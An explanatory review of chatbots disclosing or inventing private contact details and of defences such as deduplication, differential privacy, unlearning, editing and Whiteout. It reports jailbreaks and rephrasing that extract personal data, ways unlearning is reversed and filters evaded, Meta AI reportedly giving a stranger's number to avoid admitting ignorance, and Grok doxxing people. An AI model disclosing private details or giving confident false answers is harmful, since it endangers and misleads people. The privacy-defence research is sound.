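| June 2025 | Meta AI | A train company's helpline | An unconnected man's number | Unknown; may be partly invented |
| December 2025 | Grok | The addresses of 33 named people | Current home addresses for 10 of them | Web search |
| May 2026 | Gemini | Customer service | A software developer's number | Unknown |
| 2026 | ChatGPT | A reporter's phone number and address | Real details, both out of date | Web search |
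| November 2026 | Gemini and ChatGPT | Shops, a clinic and a restaurant | An engineer's mobile number | Unknown |

### Private numbers given out for businesses

In June 2025, the Guardian reported that a British man had asked Meta's WhatsApp assistant how to contact the train company TransPennine Express. The assistant gave him the number of a man with no connection to the company. Meta said that the number was publicly available and had the same first five digits as the real helpline. *To avoid admitting ignorance, Meta AI says man’s number is a company* (Belanger, 2025) compares the problem with the misdialled calls that people get when their number is one digit away from a restaurant's.

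UK phone numbers usually have 11 digits, so a model that recalled the first five and made up the rest would produce one of a million possible numbers. Many of those are in use, which makes partial invention plausible. The model could also have memorised the number from a web page, or found it through a search. The assistant's explanations do not show which of these happened, because a model cannot reliably report where its output came from. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach*, calls the event a leak, although nobody has established that the model had stored the number.

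Meta's assistant had also given strangers a Business Insider reporter's phone number. According to Futurism, the reporter discovered this when people added him to a WhatsApp group and asked him questions in Spanish. One of them had saved his number as "Meta AI". The cause remained unclear.

Eileen Guo described more cases in MIT Technology Review in May 2026. In one, a software developer in Israel began to get customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. Novak (2026) discusses the article in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* and notes that people commonly assume such numbers come from training data. The developer's number may have come from there, but Gemini may also have guessed it.

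Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no*, reports the most puzzling case. A 39-year-old Spanish engineer received at least eight calls and messages meant for businesses between August and October 2026. The first came from a woman who wanted a refund from an online pharmacy. She sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Others asked about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes and a car wash. When he could trace the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash, but a Russian man looking for work as a cook had got the number from ChatGPT.

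The mistake also exposed private information about the people who contacted him. One woman, believing she was writing to a clinic, sent him her name, her photograph and an enquiry about a gynaecological treatment.

Experts disagree about the cause. The engineer has had the number since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company. In Elia's *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (2026), the AI safety researcher Linda Petrini finds it plausible that the chatbots are retrieving a number that some web pages associate with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may generate the number without any such record, because some wrong outputs come up more often than others. Google also suggested that the model had made the number up, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's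 personal phone number* (2026). An ordinary Google search for the number found nothing.

Neither explanation is complete. The failed search makes live retrieval less likely, but a page that has since disappeared could still be in the training data. An old listing would explain why the number came up for one business, but not why it came up for a pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a restaurant. Chance cannot explain the match either. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and start with 6 or 7, so two models choosing at random would agree about once in 200 million tries. If the models invented the number, they must share a strong tendency to produce it, perhaps because its digits form a simple pattern.

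Google and OpenAI could narrow down the cause by switching off web search and asking their models for the phone numbers of many businesses. If the models still gave the engineer's number, live search could not be the cause. A search of archived web pages might then show whether a business had ever used that number.

### How search changes the problem

Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chatbot with a search engine can find contact details that the model itself cannot recall. They tested jailbreaks on ChatGPT and also typed plain questions into the New Bing, a Microsoft chatbot that combined OpenAI's technology with web search. They gave it a person's name and some context, such as a university. The table compares the results with the best that any version of the multi-step jailbreak achieved on ChatGPT.

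| Detail | ChatGPT, multi-step jailbreak | New Bing, plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Professors' email addresses | 2 of 50 (4%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Professors' phone numbers | 0 of 50 (0%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Frequent Enron addresses | 52 of 88 (59%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Infrequent Enron addresses | 0 of 100 (0%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

Li and colleagues attribute most of the difference to web search. The New Bing pointed to much the same websites as ordinary Bing, and it could copy an email address from a professor's own web page. Some of the correct addresses were personal and outside the university's domain, so a model could not have built them from the university's usual format. One professor had written "[at]" in place of the @ sign to keep automated programs from collecting the address, and the chatbot converted it back on request.

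Search helped the New Bing much less with the Enron addresses, because it found only pages that store the email files, and most of the names and addresses were not directly readable there. The high score for frequent Enron addresses may therefore be partly due to guessing.

The researchers also asked the New Bing to list people and their email addresses, giving it only an organisation or email domain. It got 14 of 21 right for universities, all 21 for Enron's domain and 3 of 10 for other domains in the Enron data. When they asked for more examples, the later ones were more often repeated or wrong. A spammer could collect addresses this way without knowing anyone's name.

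A model with a search tool could answer such questions even if it had memorised no personal information. Developers therefore cannot prevent these disclosures by cleaning the training data, but they can restrict what the chatbot looks up or repeats.

### Chatbots that look people up

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, gave out addresses on a larger scale. In December 2025, Wilkins reported in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address* that Grok seemed to have posted a media founder's home address on the social network X. (Doxxing means publishing someone's private details without their consent.) Days later, Harrison Dupré described in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* a test of the free web version with the names of 33 people who were not public figures.

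Some of the prompts to Grok contained little more than a name and the word "address". Ten prompts returned the person's current home address, seven a former home address and four a work address. In about a dozen cases, Grok gave details of other people, often as a list of people with similar names. It refused outright only once. It also gave unrequested details, including phone numbers, email addresses, and relatives' names and addresses.

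Ten out of 33 is 30 per cent, but the sample is too small to give a precise rate. Even if the names had been drawn at random from a larger group, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 47 per cent. The rate could also be quite different in other countries, where companies may sell home addresses less freely than in the United States.

Web search is the most likely source of the addresses. Sherman (2026) points out in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, that Grok's replies credited some of them to a data broker, a company that collects and sells people's details. Others may have come from old personal websites or public social media pages. xAI's terms of service prohibit using Grok to violate a person's privacy. The company did not respond to Harrison Dupré's request for comment.

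ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests in the same test, citing privacy. In January 2026, Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide "someone's home address", and all four refused. But the question didn't name anyone, so the chatbots had no particular address to find even if they had agreed.

After the refusals, Sherman asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to find a home address. Gemini, which had already offered to help find a professional's office address, then named several sites that sell or publish home addresses. ChatGPT described such services without naming any, but listed ten when Sherman asked for them. Both added warnings about stalking and harassment. Two or three polite questions were enough to learn where to look, though the refusals had some effect because the user still had to run the search.

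ChatGPT did not always refuse requests for personal information. When Novak asked several chatbots for his own phone number, ChatGPT gave a real one that was some years out of date. The number seems to have come from a PDF of a freedom of information request that Novak made to a US agency in 2016. ChatGPT also gave an old home address from the same document. When asked for another number in California, it gave one belonging to a different man with the same name.

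Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all withheld Novak's phone number. Novak tried mild deception, telling Grok that it was a matter of life and death and telling Claude that he had known the number but forgotten it, and neither disclosed it. The only disclosure of an old private number came in response to a plain request. Perplexity did give Novak's user name on the messaging service Signal, and Gemini correctly identified him as the owner of a number that he gives out publicly.

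Grok's refusal may mean xAI had tightened its rules since December. But Novak tested only one name, a journalist's, and asked for a phone number rather than an address, so the two results are hard to compare.

The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026) describes ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information. For details, the note refers readers to Guo's article rather than a paper. Published methods and counts would let readers compare chatbots on the same names, which the journalists' small tests do not allow.

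### Whether easier access makes public details more harmful

Most of the addresses that Grok gave were probably already online, so some people conclude that the chatbot did little harm. Novak recalls that American cities once gave every home a phone book that listed nearly all residents' numbers and addresses. Harrison Dupré acknowledges the argument that Grok only sifts through databases that already exist and generally do not violate US federal privacy law. Sherman accepts that a violent person could find a data broker through a search engine, and blames the brokers for selling addresses.

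The counterargument is that the effort of finding information protects people. Sherman compares a public record in a filing cabinet with the same record on a broker's website. To get the paper copy, a stalker has to know roughly where the person lives, visit a government office and perhaps wait. On the website, the stalker needs only a name and perhaps an approximate age, and pays a few dollars or less. Far more people can therefore get the record online, including people who act on impulse.

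By this reasoning, a chatbot removes some of the remaining effort. Broker sites are cluttered, hard to read, and mix up people with the same name. Harrison Dupré found Grok efficient at checking the sites' records against social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. A stalker can get a finished profile in one reply instead of compiling it by hand.

*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes an experiment with IcebergExplorer, a system that searches the web and combines what it finds about a person. The participants had agreed to a privacy audit of their public information. In one case, the system went from a starting detail to the person's homepage, and from there to a social media account about hobbies. The audits produced sensitive insights from sources that the participants did not know about.

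The researchers then used the profiles to recommend jobs, recommend products and write post titles meant to appeal to the person. IcebergExplorer won at least 90 per cent of its comparisons with language models that had no search, and between 70 and 80 per cent of those with models that had both search and extended reasoning. Combining sources therefore yields more than a simple search does. But the comparisons were with other AI systems, so they do not show how much time an attacker would save over searching by hand.

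How much the saving matters depends on the attacker. A determined stalker who is willing to pay a broker gains little from a chatbot, but someone who is briefly angry or has a list of a thousand names gains much more. The argument from existing databases is therefore weaker for casual or large-scale searches than for a single, well-motivated one.

It also doesn't cover errors. A search engine shows the page where a number appears, so the user can often see how old it is and whose it is, while a chatbot may give only the number. In the Spanish case, an ordinary search for the number returned nothing, so the engineer's callers would probably never have reached him without the chatbots. Grok's lists of people with similar names are a more serious risk, because they could send a stalker to a stranger's home.

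### What a person can demand

The quickest remedy is usually a request to the company that runs the chatbot. OpenAI, Google and Meta have offered online forms for reporting personal details in a chatbot's answers. The forms may ask for the prompt or a screenshot as evidence. The engineer had a screenshot because an angry customer sent him one, but someone who only gets unexplained calls may never learn which chatbot to complain about. If the detail came from web search, the person also needs to contact the site that publishes it, since another chatbot could find the same page.

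People in the European Union have stronger rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They can ask a company what data it holds about them, have inaccurate data corrected and, in some circumstances, have data erased. The company must normally respond within a month, but it can take longer over complex requests and can refuse erasure on certain grounds, such as freedom of expression. Petrini says the engineer could use these rights to ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number.

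It is less clear whether these rights apply to the model's weights. If the weights contain personal data, a person might be able to demand a change to the model itself. Otherwise, the company may only have to stop the chatbot from showing the detail.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores fragments of language and the statistical relations between them, not information about identifiable people. Storing a model would therefore not count as processing personal data. People could still use their data protection rights over what a chatbot receives and produces, but not over the model. The authority knew that attacks could extract training data, but thought they might take disproportionate effort.

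The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, disagreed in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract training data about individuals from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that a user would obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

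Extraction experiments can become legal evidence under this test. A model that had learnt Odile Marrash's invented number in training and gave it in one of every 50 replies to an ordinary question would almost certainly fail. The case would be harder if the model gave the number only once in 30,000 replies, and only to someone who had the chess club's page. An authority would also need to separate memorised details from guesses.

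The evidence fits the Board's approach better than Hamburg's, since the repetition attack on ChatGPT cost only about $200, which is hardly a disproportionate effort. But the answer may differ from one model to another, because extraction rates are low for most ordinary people's details. The Board also says in its opinion that an authority could, in serious cases, order a developer to delete a model it had trained unlawfully.

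The best-known complaints have been about false statements, not memorised contact details. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a public figure the wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking everything about the person. In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint for a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. The answer also included true details, such as his home town.

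Two German court rulings are indirectly relevant. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts, so people cannot assume that such training is unlawful. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled in a copyright case that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics. The case was not about personal data, but its reasoning is hard to reconcile with the view that a model's weights hold only statistical relations.

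Since January 2025, California's main privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Californians can ask a business to delete or correct their personal information, but the law has large gaps for data copied from the web. The right to deletion covers only information the business collected from the person, and the law excludes much publicly available information.

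Another California law, the Delete Act, is more useful against searches like Grok's. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use a state website to send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers, who had to begin processing the requests in August. Brokers can keep exempt information, including certain public records, so a chatbot may still find a person's address.

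## Which defences work, and against which attacks?

To counter memorisation, developers can clean the data before training, limit what the model learns from each text during training, alter the weights afterwards, or control the replies that users see. Only controlling replies helps when a chatbot finds a phone number through a live web search.

### Removing duplicates

Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, so the defence that takes the least work is to remove the duplicates. One common method builds a sorted index of the training data and removes extra copies of any run of at least 50 tokens. Another compares whole documents and removes near-duplicates.

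Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that text occurring ten times in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as text occurring once. They compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on the web corpus C4 and the other on a deduplicated copy. In a million samples from each, the first model reproduced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character stretches of its training data and the second reproduced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. Deduplication did not make the model worse at predicting text.

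Other tests found smaller benefits. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports only a slight drop in memorisation for Pythia models trained on a deduplicated Pile, perhaps because training made one and a half passes through the smaller corpus. Carlini and colleagues found that deduplicating C4 reduced memorisation of passages with up to about 100 copies in the original corpus, but not of those with more. They suspect the software missed some near-copies.

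Near-copies of a passage can make a model memorise it almost as strongly as exact copies do. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted ten copies of invented 100-token passages in books, fine-tuned a model on the books, and used membership inference to measure how strongly it had memorised the passages. The AUROC was 0.90 for exact copies and 0.87 when four tokens differed in each copy, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. A filter that looks for 50-token repeats will miss these near-copies if the four changes are evenly spaced. In the Pile, almost 30 per cent of repeated sequences have at least one near-copy with four or fewer changes.

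If the fictitious chess club posts the same notice every month, with Odile Marrash's number and a new meeting date, a filter for exact repeats might keep every version. It would also keep ten pages that give her number in ten different sentences, because a phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), which introduced the 50-token method, warns that the method is not enough to remove sensitive data such as bank passwords and medical records.

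### Scrubbing, and what it does to other people

In tests by Lukas and colleagues, scrubbing personal details from the training data cut measured leakage almost to zero, but scrubbing misses any detail the software fails to recognise. Nazare and colleagues cite evidence that it scales poorly to huge, uncurated collections. Scrubbing every phone number also removes helpline and shop numbers that users may want, and some tasks, such as those in healthcare, may require personal details.

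Removing only some people's details from the training data can expose other people's. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on encyclopaedia text into which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus, each exactly once. They prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and recorded every training address in its replies. Then they deleted those addresses from the data and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. The researchers had to repeat the process four times before the same prompts produced no more addresses.

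Borkar and colleagues also retrained five models without deleting anything, as controls, because retraining alone changes a model slightly. In all five trials, the models trained after deletions revealed more distinct addresses than the controls. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect. The newly exposed addresses already had low perplexity in the original model, which suggests that it had nearly memorised them.

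Adding addresses also increased the risk to those already in the data. Sampling extracted 57 addresses when half were in the training data and 283 when all were. In the most extreme comparison, extraction of the original addresses rose about 7.5-fold. Later training on similar text could also make an earlier address extractable for the first time. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases, and all but 10 disappeared when they removed later text that overlapped with the names in the addresses.

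These results favour scrubbing everyone's details at once over handling deletion requests one at a time. A developer who deletes Marrash's address and retrains has to test again whether the model reveals anyone else's. Borkar and colleagues studied fine-tuning on small datasets, so the size of the effect in pretraining is unknown.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the outcome of training. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* a dataset, *D′* the same dataset with one record blanked out, and *S* any set of possible outcomes. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every choice of *D*, *D′* and *S*,

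P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

To meet this condition, developers usually calculate how each text in a training batch would adjust the model's weights, shrink any adjustment above a fixed size, and add random noise to the total. The noise hides the contribution of any one text.

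The best-known example of differentially private training is VaultGemma, an open Google model with 1 billion parameters. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Ignoring the tiny δ, training on one sequence can make any outcome at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Suppose the chess club's page occupies a single sequence, and a model trained without it has a one in 10 million chance of giving Marrash's number in reply to some prompt. Training on the page can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in 10 million. The same limit applies to jailbreaks, translated prompts and any fixed number of repeated queries. In membership inference, a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unseen records can therefore correctly flag at most about 7.4 per cent of training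 records.

The guarantee is much weaker for details that are easy to guess. If a model that had never seen Marrash's email address would guess it 5 per cent of the time, the limit allows a model trained on it to produce it up to 37 per cent of the time. The guarantee also weakens when a document is repeated. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and its privacy calculation treats each copy as a separate record. For seven copies, e^ε becomes e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so the guarantee gives almost no protection. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in their blog post *VaultGemma* that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in one sequence but can generally supply one that occurs in many. Kandpal and colleagues therefore consider deduplication necessary even with differential privacy.

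Google gave VaultGemma, which it trained with differential privacy, the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and compared its output with the next 50. Google detected no memorisation, even when it allowed for differences of up to 10 per cent, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. But the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Google saw no personal information in the memorised outputs of any Gemma 3 model, all of which it trained without differential privacy. A test that requires a long match can also miss a correct phone number in a sentence that otherwise differs from the original.

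The main drawback is lower model quality. The table compares VaultGemma with a recent model of similar size and with GPT-2, from 2019. The first three rows are scores on standard tests. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), in which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had the models write encyclopaedia articles and used software to check each claim.

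| Measure | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Correct claims in articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims in articles about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

On the science articles, VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2, although those Wikipedia articles are newer than GPT-2. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J with differential privacy, both human judges and the checking software found more false claims, though the software often disagreed with the judges.

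Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, in 15 passes over the data. Without noise, the pretrained model learnt facts that occurred once per pass. When ε was 13 or lower, it learnt none, not even those that occurred 60 times per pass. These thresholds do not transfer directly to VaultGemma, because Google trained it on batches of about 518,000 sequences, which reduces the effect of the noise. But the method treats a private phone number and an obscure historical fact the same way, so protecting the phone number makes the fact harder to learn. The model may then give a wrong answer instead of "I don't know".

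Developers can save money by using differential privacy only in fine-tuning. This protects the fine-tuning data but not what the model memorised in pretraining, so Sinha and colleagues warn that it can create a false sense of security.

### Unlearning and how people reverse it

Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The surest method is to retrain the model without that data, but this is too expensive to do for each request and can expose other people's details. Most methods instead continue training the existing model. Gradient ascent, for example, reverses ordinary training by making the unwanted text less probable.

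Training a model to withhold personal details can damage its other abilities, so it is hard to know when to stop. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) ran gradient ascent on Llama 3.2 until it no longer gave the protected details. Its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 0.71 to 0.32. A related method, negative preference optimisation, cut Gemma 3's score on ARC-Easy from 0.86 to 0.03 and left it producing gibberish. Gentler settings of these methods stopped at most a third of the leaks. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the researchers left out the ordinary training examples that developers often add to preserve a model's abilities.

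Even successful unlearning may not last. Ha and colleagues cite studies in which attackers recovered supposedly forgotten information by rephrasing a question or by retraining the model on a few related examples. Rounding the weights to lower precision, which people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware, can also bring the information back. The usual explanation is that unlearning suppresses the most direct way of retrieving the information but leaves the information in the weights.

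Prompting in another language may also recover information that unlearning was meant to remove. Nazare and colleagues report earlier findings that facts deleted in English typically survived in Spanish or Chinese. Since their own French prompts recovered phone numbers from multilingual models, a developer should test unlearning in every language the model handles well.

### Editing the memorised passages

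Model editing calculates a change to particular weights instead of training the model further. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) gave a model prefixes from its training data to find out which memorised details it reproduced. They then changed the weights so that the same prefixes led to a dummy email address or the text "phone_number".

Their method treats part of each layer as a lookup table, in which an internal pattern, the key, retrieves another pattern, the value. For each layer, they calculate the change in weights as

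Δ = (V* − V₀*) K*ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹

*K** contains the keys that the private passages produce, *V₀** the values those keys now retrieve, and *V** the values that would produce the placeholder. *K₀* contains keys from a sample of Wikipedia, which limits the effect on other text. The method estimates how much each layer contributes to the leaked detail and divides the change among the layers accordingly.

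In the largest test, Ruzzetti and colleagues edited GPT-J to remove every email address, phone number and web address that they had extracted. They report that leaks from true prefixes fell from 2,655 to 5, and leaks from prompts containing a name fell from 114 to 0. The figure of 2,655 seems to contain an adding error, because their separate counts add up to 2,179 and the difference, 476, is exactly the count for one type of test. The researchers also counted many details up to three times, because they tried prefixes of three lengths. Neither problem changes the conclusion that the edit removed nearly all the leaks they tested.

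The edited model scored the same or nearly the same as before on most standard tests. It also revealed no correct details that the original model had withheld, so the ripple effect did not appear here. By comparison, DeMem, an unlearning method that trains a model to paraphrase instead of reciting, removed 94 per cent of the email leaks that the longest prefixes drew from GPT-J, but only 51 per cent of those they drew from GPT-Neo 1.3B.

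The method has been demonstrated only on three models from 2021, and it requires access to the training data. It also protects only the details the developer has already found. Ruzzetti and colleagues leave repeated queries for future work, and they did not test prompts in other languages or attempts to restore the details by retraining.

### Overwriting a detail with a false one

Whiteout, the method that Ha and colleagues propose, teaches the model a false version of a personal detail. After someone verifies a person's request, the developer chooses the false version. For a home address, software combines a common house number and street name with a real city and checks that the address does not exist. False email addresses use invalid domains, and false birthdays are random dates. The model itself then writes about ten varied sentences stating the false detail, and the developer uses them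 for ordinary fine-tuning. Reasoning models also need examples of the reasoning that leads to the false answer.

Training a model to give a false birthday suppresses the true one because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. If training raises the false birthday's probability to 0.999 after a given question, the true one can have at most 0.001. This limit applies only to prompts for which the false answer becomes that likely.

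Ha and colleagues first surveyed how often Llama 3.2 gave personal details for 28 public figures. They report a precise birthday in every case, a consistent email address in 58 per cent and a consistent home address in 54 per cent. These two percentages are not rates of verified leaks, because a model can repeat the same invented address every time.

The researchers then tested Whiteout on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and six open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, using the details of 21 public figures and 29 invented people. Where a model gave varying or nonsensical email or home addresses, they first trained it to give an invented one. The tests of details that models had memorised in their original training therefore rest largely on famous people's birthdays, which are easy to find and probably occur many times in the training data.

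Before treatment, the open models gave the targeted details in at least 88 per cent of replies on average. Afterwards, none of the seven models gave any in the tests, whether the question was direct or indirect. The researchers collected only 100 replies to direct questions for each detail, so the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, but other evidence suggests it was much lower. In a case study of one person's birthday, the probability of the correct month fell from 99 to 0.14 per cent, and those of the correct day and year fell to about zero.

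Ten sentences were enough even when the researchers had taught Llama 3.2 the original detail with 1,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, it took 100 sentences. Scores on reasoning tests changed little, even when the researchers protected 500 details at once. Treating and testing one detail on GPT-4o mini cost about $0.14.

Ha and colleagues also attacked the treated versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Phi-3-mini. None of the following recovered a protected detail:

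- telling the model not to refuse, to give a different answer or to give only a real address
- supplying part of the answer, such as the birth year or city
- pairing the question with one about an unprotected person
- searching for a jailbreak with GCG, the automated method that PIG adapted
- rounding the weights to 4 bits
- retraining the model on four of the five protected details to see whether the fifth returned
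- using gradient ascent to unlearn the false details

The model was not refusing, so jailbreaks designed to bypass refusals had nothing to bypass. Consistent with this, a membership test scored the true birthdays like dates the model had never seen and the false ones like training data.

Ha and colleagues did not test phone numbers, prompts in other languages or true prefixes. The lack of true-prefix tests matters most, because Whiteout might train a model to give a false number when someone asks about Marrash, yet leave it able to correctly complete the sentence from the club's page.

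### The objection that the model then states falsehoods

Whiteout is designed to make a model misinform its users. Users can tell from a refusal that the answer is unavailable, but they may mistake a false birthday for a fact. More than 80 per cent of the treated models' replies matched the false value exactly, so a user who asks twice to check will usually get the same wrong answer. Someone filling in a form or trying to distinguish two people with the same name could rely on that answer.

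The person who requested the change may accept this, but it can harm other people. Ha and colleagues avoid real home addresses so that nobody looking for a judge goes to a stranger's home. They consider a shared birthday harmless because so many people have the same one. Phone numbers would be harder because an unused number may later go to a new customer, who would then receive the calls. Numbers reserved for fiction avoid this problem, but anyone who recognises one will know it is false.

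The same technique can also spread misinformation. The researchers used five sentences for each fact to change the White House's address and the starting date of the First World War in two open models. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected some of their attempts to alter well-known facts, but nobody can impose such checks on people who modify an open model on their own computers.

Ha and colleagues argue for overwriting a personal detail because a refusal only hides it, leaving it in the model for a jailbreak to reach. That is a good reason to overwrite a home address that could put someone in danger, but a weaker reason to falsify a birthday that anyone can read on Wikipedia. A developer might reduce the harm by also training the chatbot to decline the question, so that most users would never see the false answer. The Whiteout experiments do not cover that combination.

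### Controls at the point of use

Refusal takes little effort and protects people from casual requests for their information. When Ha and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, its safeguards blocked home addresses, so they had to use the published addresses of landmarks instead. But a jailbreak or further training may still make a model reveal what it has memorised.

An output filter checks a reply before the user sees it. The simplest version looks for patterns, such as a run of digits in the format of a phone number. It can stop a number whether it came from the model's weights, an uploaded file or a web search. However, an attacker can ask for the number in words or in code, so the reply doesn't match the pattern. Ha and colleagues cite studies in which jailbreaks got past such filters.

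The larger problem is that a phone number's format does not show whose it is. A filter that blocks every number protects Marrash but also stops users from getting a pharmacy's or train company's number. Allowing only verified business numbers would help large companies more than small clubs. Some numbers are also both personal and public, such as Marrash's own number, which the club publishes so that people can reserve a board.

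A filter could instead block only the numbers of people who have asked for protection, but the operator would then have to keep a list of the details it wants to hide. Scrambling the stored numbers would not help much if the list leaked, because a computer can quickly scramble all 10 million seven-digit numbers and look for matches. The filter would also have to identify the person in question if the same number could appear legitimately elsewhere.

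Rate limits make repeated queries harder, but an attacker can open more accounts. If a model gives Marrash's number in 2 per cent of replies, an attacker limited to 20 queries per account has a 33 per cent chance of seeing it with one account and a 98 per cent chance with ten. Limits work best against attackers who want many people's details, and for details the model rarely reveals. They offer no protection if the model gives the number on the first try.

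The table compares how well these defences work against five kinds of attack. "Untested" means that none of the studies named here or earlier measured the defence against that attack. The table leaves out attribute inference, which does not depend on memorised data.

| Defence | True prefix | Request using a name, including jailbreaks | Untargeted sampling or repetition | Membership inference | Translated prompt |
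|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Helps for text with up to about 100 copies | Untested | About 21 times less training text in one test | Weakened two of three tests | Untested |
| Scrubbing | Near zero for details the software recognises | Untested | Near zero for details the software recognises | Untested | Untested |
| Differential privacy | No memorisation detected in VaultGemma | Limited in theory; untested | Extraction fell from 23% to 3% in fine-tuned GPT-2 | Limited in theory | Limited in theory; untested |
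| Unlearning | DeMem removed 51–94% of email leaks | Can work at a high cost in quality; rephrasing can reverse it | Untested | Untested | Often fails |
| Private Memorization Editing | Removed nearly all known leaks | Removed all known leaks from name prompts; jailbreaks untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Whiteout | Untested | No leaks in tests | Untested | True birthdays no longer detectable | Untested |
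| Refusal | Hides some text; fine-tuning can restore it | Stops many plain requests; jailbreaks can succeed | Failed against repetition in 2023 | Does not block tests that use token probabilities | Untested |
| Output filter | Untested | Jailbreaks can succeed | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Rate limit | Reduces repeated sampling; calculated only | Reduces repeated sampling; calculated only | Untested | Untested | Untested |
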